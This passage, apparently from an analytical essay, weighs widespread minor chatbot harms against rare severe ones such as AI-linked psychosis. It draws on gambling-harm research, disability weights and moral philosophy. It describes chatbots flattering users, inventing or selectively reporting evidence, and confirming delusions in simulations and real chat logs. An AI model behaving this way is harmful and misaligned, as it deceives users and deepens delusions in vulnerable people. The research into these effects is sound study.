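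Razak, Davey Smith and Subramanian, in *The Idea of Uniform Change*, question whether Rose's approach should still assume that a whole population moves together. Data on Swedish teenagers in *Trends in adolescent psychosomatic complaints* give reason for doubt. The teenagers' average score for health complaints rose from 7.5 in 1985/86 to 12.0 in 2017/18, and the scores became more spread out, with the standard deviation growing from 4.9 to 6.8. The researchers also looked for a separate cluster of very troubled students and found none. This is a sensible test for a vulnerable group, but it works only if the group is fairly large. A group making up one in 10,000 students would have contributed about one person to the study's 12,186.

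Anyone estimating harm should therefore count severe cases directly and not calculate them from an average shift.

### A simulated user and a flattering chatbot

One cause could also produce severe cases without shifting everybody in the same direction. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who is unsure whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are safe, and she starts out 50% sure of it. Each round of conversation has four steps:

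1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report. With a probability called the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
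4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

With these numbers, a report in favour of the falsehood multiplies its odds by 1.5, and a report against it divides them by 1.5. If she starts out 50% sure of the falsehood, one report for it takes her to 60%, and a second takes her to 69%. Once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it, she is over 99% sure. Chandra and colleagues call reaching that level within 100 rounds a catastrophic delusional spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

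An impartial chatbot supports the truth 60% of the time whatever the user says, so fewer than 1 in 100 conversations end in a spiral. A sycophantic chatbot supports whichever opinion the user states, so as she leans towards the falsehood and states it more often, she hears more support for it.

Chandra and colleagues also tested two remedies: a chatbot that never invents evidence, and a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic but has to work out how often.

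| Chatbot | User | How often spirals happened |
|---|---|---|
| May invent evidence | Assumes it is impartial | More often than with an impartial chatbot even at a sycophancy rate of 0.1, rising to half of conversations at a rate of 1 |
| Reports only true evidence | Assumes it is impartial | Less often, but still more than with an impartial chatbot from a rate of 0.1 |
| May invent evidence | Knows it may be sycophantic | Much less often, but more than with an impartial chatbot at rates from 0.1 to 0.5; the risk declines from 0.6 because the flattery becomes obvious |
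| Reports only true evidence | Knows it may be sycophantic | Less often than with an unsuspecting user, but more than with an impartial chatbot from a rate of 0.2 |

A truthful chatbot can mislead because it chooses which truths to report. In 64% of rounds, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports the falsehood. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot can therefore report evidence that supports her 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial one. Once an unsuspecting user is about 71% sure of the falsehood, the evidence she hears supports it more than half the time. Selective truths are also harder to detect than made-up evidence, which may be why informed users did worse with the truthful chatbot than with the one that made things up.

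Knowing about flattery does not always protect real people either. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected that his chatbot was flattering him, but kept spiralling.

The simulated users all start with the same belief, but some become sure of the truth and others of the falsehood. A trial that reported only the average could miss both changes, as with the opposing views on gun control.

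This pattern fits neither the salt analogy, where the whole distribution shifts, nor the peanut analogy, where only some people are vulnerable. Every user is at risk and none is especially vulnerable, but the distribution splits, and luck in the early rounds largely determines who ends up deluded. Severe cases would then be evidence of a problem with the product even if most other users had come to hold truer beliefs.

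The simulation does not estimate how often real people spiral. Chandra and colleagues chose its settings arbitrarily, though they report that the overall pattern does not depend strongly on them. The rate does depend heavily on the starting belief. A man who starts by giving himself a 1 in 1,000 chance of having overturned physics would need to hear 29 more reports for his theory than against it, instead of 12.

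Chandra and colleagues argue that if even a perfect reasoner is vulnerable, we should not be surprised when people are. But the simulated user, unlike a real person, can't ask a friend or close the chat. And in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a single conversation with an ordinary sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together rather than splitting them further apart. Splitting may require much longer conversations, or beliefs that people care about more.

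### Feedback between user and chatbot

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose a feedback loop that could operate in anyone but would do the most damage in vulnerable people. The title refers to a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. A user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot, trained partly on people's approval, confidently confirms it. The user becomes more certain and writes more about it, and the chatbot then uses those messages in generating its next reply.

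Unlike the perfect reasoner in the simulation, the users in this account have ordinary human biases. They prefer evidence that fits what they already believe, and they may treat a fluent chatbot as a companion whose opinion counts. Dohnány and colleagues expect the greatest risk among people with mental health problems. For example, people with psychosis tend to become confident on little evidence, and people with social anxiety may prefer a chatbot because it never rejects them. But the researchers also expect subtler effects in the general population, and they acknowledge that much of their proposal is speculative.

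To test the idea, the researchers ran 300 conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot. The user began by asking whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. More paranoia in either side's message predicted more in the other side's next message. However, the researchers had told the chatbot to adopt personas, some of which reinforced paranoia. No humans took part, so the test shows how a model adapts to a paranoid conversation, but not how a person does.

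A loop like this could make one cause look like two. Suppose each rise in a user's certainty draws a reply that raises it again by a fixed fraction of that rise. If the fraction is 0.5, an initial rise of 1 point grows to 2 points in total (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If it is 0.9, the total is 10 points. This fraction might be the only difference between a well-rested user with sceptical friends who drifts slightly and a lonely, sleepless one who loses touch with reality.

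The best evidence for such a loop in real conversations comes from *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a study of 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people with delusions. An AI model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influence each other fitted the data much better than one in which the chatbot has no influence on the user.

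Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on users. The largest effect overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. For about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its earlier ones had raised the odds of endorsing a delusion at least sevenfold. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, an earlier paper on these logs, gives an example of how this can look. A user discussing whether AI is sentient brought in articles and other people's accounts as counterevidence, and the chatbot dismissed them.

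However, a chatbot's replies could predict a user's next message without causing it. A user who is becoming manic might write more delusional messages as the night goes on, whatever the chatbot replies. Mehta and colleagues also had no logs from ordinary users, so their study cannot show whether a weaker version of the loop occurs in everyone. Researchers could test this by fitting the same model to ordinary conversations labeled for mild overconfidence as well as delusions.

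### The case for a vulnerable group

Many psychiatrists put more weight on the patient's own vulnerability. In Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, the psychiatrist Keith Sakata describes 12 patients who entered hospital with severe psychosis after obsessive chatbot use. Many already had risk factors, such as mental illness, drug use or an infection. Sakata thinks AI speeds up and intensifies psychosis in vulnerable people but does not cause it. He compares it to cigarettes, which do not give every smoker lung cancer. That comparison partly supports the opposing view, because smoking raises the risk for smokers in general, not just for a separate, vulnerable group.

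*Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) lists known risk factors for psychosis, including family history, childhood trauma, cannabis, sleep loss and isolation, and adds long, solitary or night-time chatbot use. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who had never been psychotic before but had depression, took stimulant medication and had a 36-hour sleep deficit before using GPT-4o.

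This account is hard to test with individual cases. Depression, loneliness and poor sleep are common, so a psychiatrist who looks for a risk factor after someone becomes psychotic will usually find one. Some of these factors may also be part of how a chatbot harms people, not only signs that they were already vulnerable. The man with the energy source hardly sleeps because he is talking to the chatbot, and he is isolated because his wife doesn't believe in his discovery.

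Hospital records provide some support for the vulnerability account. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that Bergson and colleagues identified 28 patients whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use. The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of them and had rarely set off new ones. But 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, so a safeguard based on earlier episodes would have missed most of these patients, even if they were already vulnerable.

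Hospital records can't show milder effects in people who never see a psychiatrist. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25, including 846 who had used generative AI. Based on a screening questionnaire, 241 of these users were at elevated risk of psychosis. Of this at-risk group, 22% used AI several times a day, compared with 10% of the other users. The at-risk group was not significantly more likely to have sessions longer than 30 minutes.

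The survey also asked about delusion-like experiences with AI, which were more common among people at elevated risk but not limited to them. In the elevated-risk group, 17% agreed that AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them, compared with 3% of the low-risk group. Because the low-risk group was larger, it still accounted for 19 of the 60 people who agreed.

Across all users, people with more symptoms of psychosis risk reported more of these experiences (a correlation of 0.40). Within the low-risk group the correlation was only 0.11. This difference does not necessarily mean there are two separate groups, because correlations usually shrink when researchers look at only part of a range. Both questionnaires also ask about unusual or suspicious ideas, so a suspicious person may score high on both even if chatbots have no effect. Buck and Maheux surveyed everyone only once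 and do not claim that AI caused the symptoms.

### Evidence that could settle the question

The most informative test is to make a chatbot less sycophantic and see whether mild and severe effects decrease together, because the explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Mild overconfidence | Delusions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone shifts | Falls slightly in most users | Fall by a larger proportion |
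| A separate group reacts to sycophancy | Hardly changes | Fall, but only in that group |
| Everyone has a feedback loop, but its strength varies | Falls slightly in most users | Fall most in people with strong loops |
| Users split by luck | The average may not change, but the spread narrows | Fall even among people with no risk factors |

The size of any fall in severe cases also helps to test whether everyone shifts. If everyone had shifted by 0.2 standard deviations, undoing that shift would reduce the number of people beyond 2 standard deviations by 37% and the number beyond 3 by 47%. If delusions fell by 90% while ordinary users' certainty stayed the same, it would be much more likely that the severe cases come from a separate group. A fall in both would be weaker evidence for a shared cause, because sycophancy might produce mild and severe effects in different ways, or people might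 use a less flattering chatbot less.

Model changes have already provided a rough version of this test. Psychiatric News reports that 24 of the 28 patients came to the hospital's attention after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. The records covered about 40 months, 23 of them after the release, so if cases had been spread evenly, about 16 would have fallen in that period. But ChatGPT was becoming more popular and doctors were becoming more aware of the problem, and either could explain the excess. The study also did not measure mild effects, so they can't be compared with the severe ones.

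A chatbot company could run a better test by randomly assigning users to its current model or a less sycophantic one. At the invented rate of 100 severe cases per million users a year, detecting a 47% fall would require about 540,000 users on each version for a year, even if the company could identify every case. This trial would only reduce a suspected risk, whereas it would be unethical to make the chatbot more sycophantic to see who became psychotic.

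Academic researchers could run a smaller trial that measured certainty instead of delusions. They would screen people for psychosis risk, assign them to an ordinary or a less sycophantic chatbot for several months, and compare the two groups' averages and their most certain 1% and 5%. If the less sycophantic chatbot reduced certainty by similar amounts in low-risk and high-risk people, that would be evidence of a general shift, whereas a reduction only in high-risk people would be evidence of an effect limited to a vulnerable group. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial suggested a general shift in whose advice people wanted, but that may have little to do with delusions.

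## Weighting harms and adding them up

Even if minor harms and severe cases have separate causes, we can still ask which do more damage in total. That requires a common unit. Epidemiologists use years of healthy life, which they calculate like this:

total harm = the sum, over every level of severity, of people affected × share caused by AI × severity weight × duration in years

Suppose 1,000 users sleep badly for half a year, chatbots are the cause for 40% of them, and poor sleep has a severity weight of 0.05. Chatbots have then caused a loss of 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 10 years of healthy life. For a death, the weight is 1 and the duration is the number of years the person would otherwise have lived.

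Trials, surveys and health records can in principle supply everything except the weight, which also depends on a judgement about how bad a loss is. A small change in the weight can reverse the result.

### Ways to set a severity weight

The simplest method is to sort harms into ranked levels. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) had clinicians label mistaken medical advice as risking mild harm, moderate harm, severe harm or death. They then checked whether AI models repeated the more dangerous mistakes less often. In 14 of the 21 model versions, repetition became steadily rarer as the potential harm increased.

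In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used an AI model to rate 15,555 real health conversations on a seven-point safety scale. About a fifth scored 3 or lower, which they counted as high risk. They treat the ratings as measures of risk rather than of actual harm.

Ranked levels show which harm is worse but not how much worse, so adding them up gives arbitrary results. Suppose one chatbot causes ten mild harms and another causes three severe ones. Scoring a mild harm 1 and a severe harm 3 fits the ranking and makes the first chatbot look worse, by 10 to 9. Scoring a severe harm 100 also fits the ranking but makes the second look worse, by 300 to 10.

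Disability weights are meant to solve this problem. The best-known ones come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which compares health losses around the world. According to *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, they are based on surveys in nine countries and an open internet survey. Participants read short descriptions of two people and say which is healthier. The more evenly their answers split, the closer the two conditions are in severity.

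These comparisons don't show how bad a condition is relative to death, so researchers ask another kind of question. Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, asked people to choose between two health programmes. One would save 1,000 people from immediate death, and the other would save a larger number, up to 10,000, from a lifelong illness. Someone who finds 1,000 deaths and 10,000 lifelong illnesses equally bad gives the illness a weight of about 0.1. A weight of 0.002 would mean that one death is as bad as 500 lifelong illnesses, but the choices offered to participants went no higher than 10 illnesses per death.

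### The smallest weights for cognitive conditions

The smallest cognitive weight in Bellinger (2018), *Applying methods of the global burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors*, is for borderline intellectual functioning, which corresponds roughly to an IQ of 70 to 84. The 2015 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study gave it a weight of 0.011, the same as losing a thumb, and an earlier edition gave it 0.0034. Participants read a description of someone who learns slowly at school and, as an adult, has some difficulty with complex or unfamiliar tasks but otherwise functions independently.

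That is a much larger loss than the insurance clerk's. People with borderline intellectual functioning score about 20 points below average on an IQ test, where the standard deviation is 15. On that scale, the loss of 0.2 standard deviations in the repeated fraction experiment would be 3 points. If the weight is proportional to the points lost, 3 points would have a weight of about 0.0017 using the 2015 figure, or 0.0005 using the earlier one. Both are probably too high for a chatbot user, because the experiment measured one skill immediately after people lost access to the AI, whereas IQ reflects many abilities over a lifetime.

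Bellinger, who studies chemicals that damage children's brains, thinks the official weights for cognitive impairments are too low. People asked who is "healthier" may regard someone with an intellectual disability as perfectly healthy. The 2015 weight for profound intellectual disability, which requires constant supervision, was 0.200, lower than the 0.214 for concussion. The weight for mild intellectual disability fell from 0.290 in 2004, when health professionals set it, to 0.031 in the 2010 edition, when the public did.

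Bellinger also gives a precedent for counting losses too small to diagnose. American children under five lost a total of nearly 23 million IQ points to lead exposure, compared with 17 million to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and 35,000 to brain tumours. Nearly half of the loss from lead was among the many children with the lowest blood lead levels. This calculation needs no disability weight, but it can't be used to compare lost IQ points with deaths.

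Other surveys give more reason for caution. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* reports a weight of 0.304 for borderline intellectual disability and only 0.040 for the severe form, which should have the higher weight. Nomura and colleagues found that Japanese weights differed from the global ones by more than a factor of two for 24% of conditions. Their participants' choices between the health programmes hardly depended on how severe the illness was, so the researchers had to use older answers from other countries to place the weights between 0 and 1.

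### Trading time or money

Researchers can also set a weight by asking people how much of their life they would give up to avoid a loss. Someone who would give up one week out of ten years gives the loss a weight of about 0.002. Most people probably can't say whether they would give up a day, a week or a month to keep their writing speed, yet the weights for a day and a month differ thirtyfold.

Harm can also be expressed in money, which is more familiar. If a government values a year of healthy life at $100,000, a weight of 0.002 makes a year of minor harm equivalent to losing $200. The clerk could say whether she would pay that much to keep her speed. However, richer people can pay more to avoid the same loss, so their losses count as larger unless researchers adjust for income. Another approach is to measure lost earnings. Bellinger cites a European analysis in which each lost IQ point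 reduced lifetime earnings by 17,363 euros. This approach has a similar problem, because a pensioner can lose abilities without losing any pay.

### How gambling researchers reached opposite conclusions

Gambling researchers have argued for years about whether the many people gambling harms slightly suffer more in total than the few it harms badly. They commonly measure severity with the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which has nine questions, such as whether people have bet more than they could afford to lose. A score of 1 or 2 out of 27 counts as low-risk gambling, 3 to 7 as moderate-risk, and 8 or more as problem gambling.

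In *Assessing gambling-related harm in Victoria*, Browne, Langham and colleagues (2016) estimated how much healthy life people in that Australian state lost to gambling. They attributed 50% of the loss to low-risk gamblers, 35% to moderate-risk gamblers and 15% to problem gamblers, and concluded that policy should aim to reduce harm across the community instead of concentrating on problem gambling. In *Hidden harm* (2017), the Victorian Responsible Gambling Foundation told the public that low- and moderate-risk gambling accounted for 85% of gambling harm in the state.

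The result depended on weights of about 0.14 for low-risk gamblers, 0.29 for moderate-risk gamblers and 0.44 for problem gamblers. Browne, Rawat and colleagues (2017), in *What is the harm?*, explain how they set them:

1. They took 798 people's answers to a checklist of harms from their own or someone else's gambling, and turned each set of answers into a short description.
2. They recruited 786 raters, including 51 counsellors and support workers who help gamblers.
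3. Each rater placed six descriptions on a scale from 0 to 100 that also showed other illnesses.
4. The raters then said how much of a ten-year period they would give up to avoid each set of harms.

These weights imply that a low-risk gambler would give up more than one year in ten to be free of the harm. Low-risk gamblers suffered more in total than problem gamblers because there were five to ten times as many of them, even though each one's harm had about a third of the weight.

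### Objections to the gambling estimate

Delfabbro and King (2017) objected in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling* that the definition of harm was too broad and that yes-or-no questions understate how often problem gamblers suffer. For example, someone who paid a bill late once and someone who pays late every month would both answer yes.

Delfabbro, King and Georgiou (2020), in *Opportunity Cost and Gambling*, examined the ten harms that low-risk gamblers reported most often. Six of them, including lower savings and less spending on other recreation, amounted to choosing one activity over another, just as someone who goes to a football match every week has less money for the cinema. Delfabbro and colleagues accept that gambling money needed for medicine or neglecting a child is a real harm. They suggest counting an item such as reduced savings as a harm only if gambling clearly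 caused it and the person calls it at least a moderate problem.

In *Understanding Gambling Harm*, an article for the gambling regulators' association IAGR, Delfabbro also questions adding up harms, comparing it to weighing 50 sneezes against one case of flu. A later study in Tasmania used a similar calculation and attributed more harm to recreational gamblers, who scored 0 on the index, than to moderate-risk and problem gamblers combined. The recreational gamblers had reported an average of 0.05 harms out of a possible 10. Delfabbro saw this as a sign that the method had gone wrong.

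### The replies

Browne and Rockloff (2017), in *The dangers of conflating gambling-related harm with disordered gambling*, replied that raters could give any description a weight of zero. They preferred to let gamblers, experts and the public judge which harms are trivial, rather than have researchers decide in advance. They also argued that measuring the total burden of any illness requires comparing mild and severe conditions on one scale. But they agreed that nobody had yet counted the benefits of gambling.

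*Prevalence of gambling-related harm provides evidence for the prevention paradox* (2018) partly answers the objection about trivial harms. It reports that lower-risk gamblers, as a group, accounted for more cases of some serious harms, such as job loss and domestic violence, than higher-risk gamblers did.

Letting raters answer zero still does not remove bias. Nobody can give a weight below zero, so careless answers can only raise the average for a trivial harm. If nine raters answer 0 and one misreads the question and answers 0.5, the average is 0.05. The gambling study showed signs of carelessness. The two ratings of the same descriptions agreed reasonably well (a correlation above 0.5) for 92% of the experts but only 45% of the other raters, some of whom seemed to have moved the slider the wrong way.

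The researchers tried several ways of giving unreliable raters less influence, and the weights changed by less than 0.03. A change of 0.03 is small compared with a weight of 0.44, but it is 15 times a weight of 0.002.

### Comparing gamblers with similar people

Researchers can compare gamblers' health with that of similar people instead of asking raters to imagine a gambler's life. Browne, Russell and colleagues did this in *Benchmarking gambling screens to health-state utility* (2022), using a sample of 2,603 Australians who had gambled in the past year. They weighted the sample so that people with and without gambling problems were alike in characteristics such as age and income. They also adjusted for drinking, smoking and mental illness, then compared answers to a general health questionnaire.

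The table applies the older and newer weights to the same figures for how common each group is in Victoria. The percentages of harm are rounded.

| Group | Prevalence | Weight from raters | Share of harm | Weight from matched comparison | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 9.7% | 0.14 | 48% | 0.005 | 15% |
| Moderate-risk | 3.5% | 0.29 | 36% | 0.05 | 53% |
| Problem | 1.1% | 0.44 | 17% | 0.099 | 33% |

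All the weights fell, but the low-risk weight fell most, to about 1/28 of its former size, and was not significantly different from zero. Allowing for chance, it could be as high as 0.017, in which case low-risk gamblers would account for about 36% of the harm.

The answer also depends on how researchers classify people. The 2022 study used a second questionnaire that measures harms directly. People with the lowest scores above zero had a significant loss of 0.020 and accounted for 42% of the total. On either questionnaire, about two-thirds or more of the harm fell outside the most severe group. This supports the broader claim that problem gamblers suffer only a minority of the harm, but not the claim that half of it falls on low-risk gamblers.

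Moore, Pryce and colleagues (2024), in *The association between health-related quality of life and problem gambling severity*, matched 236 people in England who had some gambling problems with 236 who had none. After adjusting for other conditions, they found no significant loss of health at any level of risk. Their sample included only 23 problem gamblers, and their health questionnaire did not cover money or relationships, so they could easily have missed a real loss.

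Adjusting for other conditions can also remove some of the harm that researchers want to measure. If gambling makes someone depressed, the depression is part of the harm. In the Australian study, the weight for problem gamblers was 0.137 without these adjustments and 0.099 with them. Researchers studying chatbots would likewise have to decide whether to adjust for loneliness and poor sleep.

### A worked example for a million users

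The following example uses invented numbers for a million chatbot users over one year. It counts only harm that chatbots caused, so the share caused by AI is 1.

| Level | Calculation | Years of healthy life lost |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm | 100,000 people × 0.002 × 1 year | 200 |
| Severe illness | 100 people × 0.5 × half a year | 25 |
| Death | 1 person × 1 × 40 years | 40 |

The million users lose a total of 200 years to minor harm and 65 years to severe harm. That averages about 1 hour 45 minutes per user for minor harm and 34 minutes for severe harm.

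The two totals are equal when the minor weight is 65 ÷ 100,000 = 0.00065. At any lower weight, the total for severe harm is larger. The two rough weights derived from borderline intellectual functioning, 0.0017 and 0.0005, fall on either side of this value, so using a different edition of the Global Burden of Disease study could change which total is larger.

Other changes can reverse it too. Each row below changes one part of the example.

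| Change | Minor harm | Severe harm | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 65 | Minor |
| Minor harm lasts three months | 50 | 65 | Severe |
| AI caused only a quarter of the minor harm | 50 | 65 | Severe |
| AI caused only a quarter of the severe harm | 200 | 16 | Minor |
| Severe illness and death are ten times rarer | 200 | 6.5 | Minor |
| Severe illness and death are five times as common | 200 | 325 | Severe |
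| Five people die instead of one | 200 | 225 | Severe |

Each of these changes is plausible. Scott Alexander's strict and loose estimates of the rate of AI psychosis differ by a factor of ten, and no study has established how long minor harms last.

The uncertainty is even larger when several numbers are in doubt at once. If between 20,000 and 200,000 people suffer minor harm for a year, at a weight between 0.0001 and 0.003, the total is between 2 and 600 years. Reporting only "200 years" makes the estimate look far more certain than it is.

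The example also leaves out moderate harm, which was the largest category in the matched gambling study. If 9,900 users lost sleep and friends for three months, at a weight of 0.03, that would add about 74 years, more than all the severe harm. An estimate that includes only people with delusions and slightly lazy readers could therefore miss a large part of the problem.

It also leaves out people other than the users. Browne and colleagues estimated that 13.8% of gambling harm in Victoria fell on people affected by someone else's gambling. For chatbots, such people would include the wife of the man who thinks he has overturned physics and the clerk's customers who receive the wrong payment.

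### When a few extreme cases dominate

In the example, one death accounts for 40 of the 65 years lost to severe harm. If deaths occur at random, averaging one a year per million users, there is a 37% chance of none in a given year and a 26% chance of two or more. The severe total would be 25 years if no one died and at least 105 if two or more people did, although the chatbot is equally dangerous in both cases.

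A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough to make up much of the total. Wealth is heavy-tailed because one billionaire in a crowd of 1,000 may own more than everyone else combined, whereas the tallest person adds almost nothing to the crowd's combined height.

Statisticians often describe heavy tails with the Pareto distribution. For harms larger than some minimum *m*,

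share of people whose harm exceeds *x* = (*m* ÷ *x*)^α

If α is 1, harms ten times as bad are ten times as rare, so harms between 0.01 and 0.1 years add up to the same total as harms between 0.1 and 1 year. If α is below 1, the most severe harms contribute most to the total, and if it is above 1, the mildest do. In the worked example, the average severe case is 325 times as bad as a minor harm but 1,000 times as rare, so the minor harms add up to more.

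With a distribution like this, a sample average can be far from the true average, which in the example is a loss of 0.000265 years per user. Most samples of 1,000 users would contain no severe case, and their average would be about 0.0002 years, a quarter too low. About one sample in 1,000 would include the person who died, and its average would be about 150 times the true average. These errors would cancel out over many samples, but a researcher usually has only one sample.

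No user can lose more than a lifetime, but the total harm in a year has no comparable limit, because a company can release a faulty model to hundreds of millions of people at once. Suppose severe harm totals 65 life-years in nine years out of ten, and 3,000 in the tenth because of a faulty model. The long-run average is then nearly 360 a year. If minor harm stays at 200 a year, severe harm is larger on average even though it is smaller in most years. There is a 59% chance that five years of records would include no bad year.

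### Whether small harms can outweigh a death

Adding up years of healthy life assumes that a lost year matters equally whoever loses it, and that enough small losses can outweigh any large one. Philosophers dispute both assumptions.

Alastair Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends **plain addition**, which implies that enough headaches could be worse than a death. Many people feel that no number of headaches could be. Norcross replies that most of us accept a speed limit that leads to more deaths than a lower one would, though its main benefit is convenience. He also argues that a death seems less bad than some large number of slightly lesser injuries, that each of those seems less bad than many slightly milder ones, and so on down to headaches. To deny that enough headaches are worse than a death, we would have to reject one of these steps or deny that they can be chained together.

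In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) gives a related reason to take tiny effects seriously. He imagines 1,000 torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the pain of the same 1,000 victims. No victim can feel the difference that any one torturer makes, but together the torturers cause agony. Parfit concludes that it is a mistake to ignore effects just because they are imperceptible.

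This argument applies best to small effects that build up in one person, such as hundreds of flattering replies to the man with the energy source. It gives less support to adding up small losses across different people. Each of Parfit's victims ends up in agony, but none of the 100,000 users with a minor harm ends up badly off.

In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), Parfit describes the view that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are, which is a reason to give **extra weight to the worst off**. If a year lost to severe harm counts five times as much as a year lost to minor harm, the severe total rises from 65 to 325, against 200 for minor harm. Any multiplier above about 3.1 reverses the order, but Parfit's argument doesn't determine what the multiplier should be. The view also concerns how well someone's life is going overall, not only how much a chatbot has harmed them. A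 poor and lonely clerk whose writing has become slightly worse may be worse off than a wealthy man who has recovered from a month of delusions.

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, T. M. Scanlon (1998) argues for **limits on adding up harms** across people. In his example, a technician, Jones, is trapped in a television transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him however many people are watching, because we have to justify our choice to each person separately. No viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's, and the viewers can't combine their complaints into a stronger one.

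Alex Voorhoeve proposes a less strict limit in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). We may add up smaller harms only if each is serious enough compared with the gravest harm on the other side. A smaller harm is serious enough if someone could reasonably save herself from it instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. She might be allowed to save her own legs instead of a stranger's life, but not to spare herself a headache.

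In the worked example, each person with a minor harm loses 0.002 years of healthy life, or about 18 hours. On Voorhoeve's view, that loss is presumably too small to weigh against a death, so all 100,000 minor harms are given no weight in the comparison.

| Rule | Minor harm | Severe harm | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 200 | 65 | Minor |
| Severe harm counts five times as much | 200 | 325 | Severe |
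| Minor harms are too small to add up against grave ones | 0 | 65 | Severe |

We can state Delfabbro's complaint about sneezes and flu more precisely as a limit on adding up harms. Such limits also weaken Browne and Rockloff's reply, because we can measure every harm on one scale and still refuse to let trivial ones outweigh a death.

Under the limits, minor harms may be serious enough to count against moderate ones but not against a death. Adding a third option can therefore change which of the first two we should choose, an awkward consequence that Voorhoeve accepts.

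The comparison also depends on whether we consider what finally happens to people or the risks they face beforehand. If all one million users face the same risks, each can expect to lose 0.0002 years to minor harm and 0.000065 to severe harm. Each would therefore expect to gain more from removing the minor harm, including anyone who later dies. But if all the severe harm falls on 20,000 vulnerable users, each of them can expect to lose 0.00325 years to it, about 16 times as much as to minor harm.

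The three rules agree when the minor weight is low enough. If it were 0.0002, minor harm would total only 20 years, and severe harm would be larger under all three. If it were 0.02, minor harm would total 2,000 years. Severe harm would then be larger only if it counted more than 30 times as much, or if we refused to add up the minor harms at all.

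## Using the estimates to set policy

Legislators have acted before anyone has settled these weights. In September and October 2026, California and New York enacted rules for chatbots that children use, and severe cases drove the legislation in both states. California's Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, according to Lecher (2026), *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Governor Kathy Hochul spoke of "too many tragic incidents" when she signed New York's law, according to Gioino (2026), *As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action*.

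Neither law would help the insurance clerk. That is a mistake only if attention to severe cases has crowded out something more valuable.

### How severe cases could mislead policymakers

People tend to overestimate dramatic causes of death. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked Americans how often people die of various causes. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, but diseases killed roughly 15 times as many. News about chatbots may likewise lead people to overestimate dramatic harms, though this is conjecture. One suggestive example is the psychiatrist John Torous, who saw hardly any of the AI psychosis patients that the news had led him to expect.

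There is more direct evidence that lawsuits and official records are biased. Under California's first chatbot law, SB 243, only someone who suffers "injury in fact" can sue (California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025)). A bereaved family can show an injury, but the clerk doesn't know that she has become slower. States can sue without waiting for someone who can show an injury. In October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws for allegedly hurting children and deceiving adults, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

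Mengesha and colleagues note that incident databases built from news reports contain too many sudden, dramatic events and too few slow, widespread ones. Reporting laws also focus on severe events. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", and laws in California and New York on the most advanced AI cover only catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control. From July 2027, SB 243 will also require chatbot companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. None of these laws requires companies to report gradual harms, such as students losing the ability to do fractions.

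A chatbot can also do well on crisis tests and still weaken its users' skills. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's results that ChatGPT's default model responded well in about 40% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm until July 2025. The figure rose to about 80% once GPT-5 became the default in August and to 92% after an October update. The fraction experiments also used GPT-5, though possibly a different version, and people who had used it solved fewer problems once it was gone. Tests about self-harm would not detect that loss.

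### The case for dealing with severe cases first

When we don't know which of two harms is larger, we have good reason to start with the one we can't undo. A clerk who has lost her speed can practise to regain it, and a regulator who neglected her this year can help her next year, but neither is possible for someone who has died.

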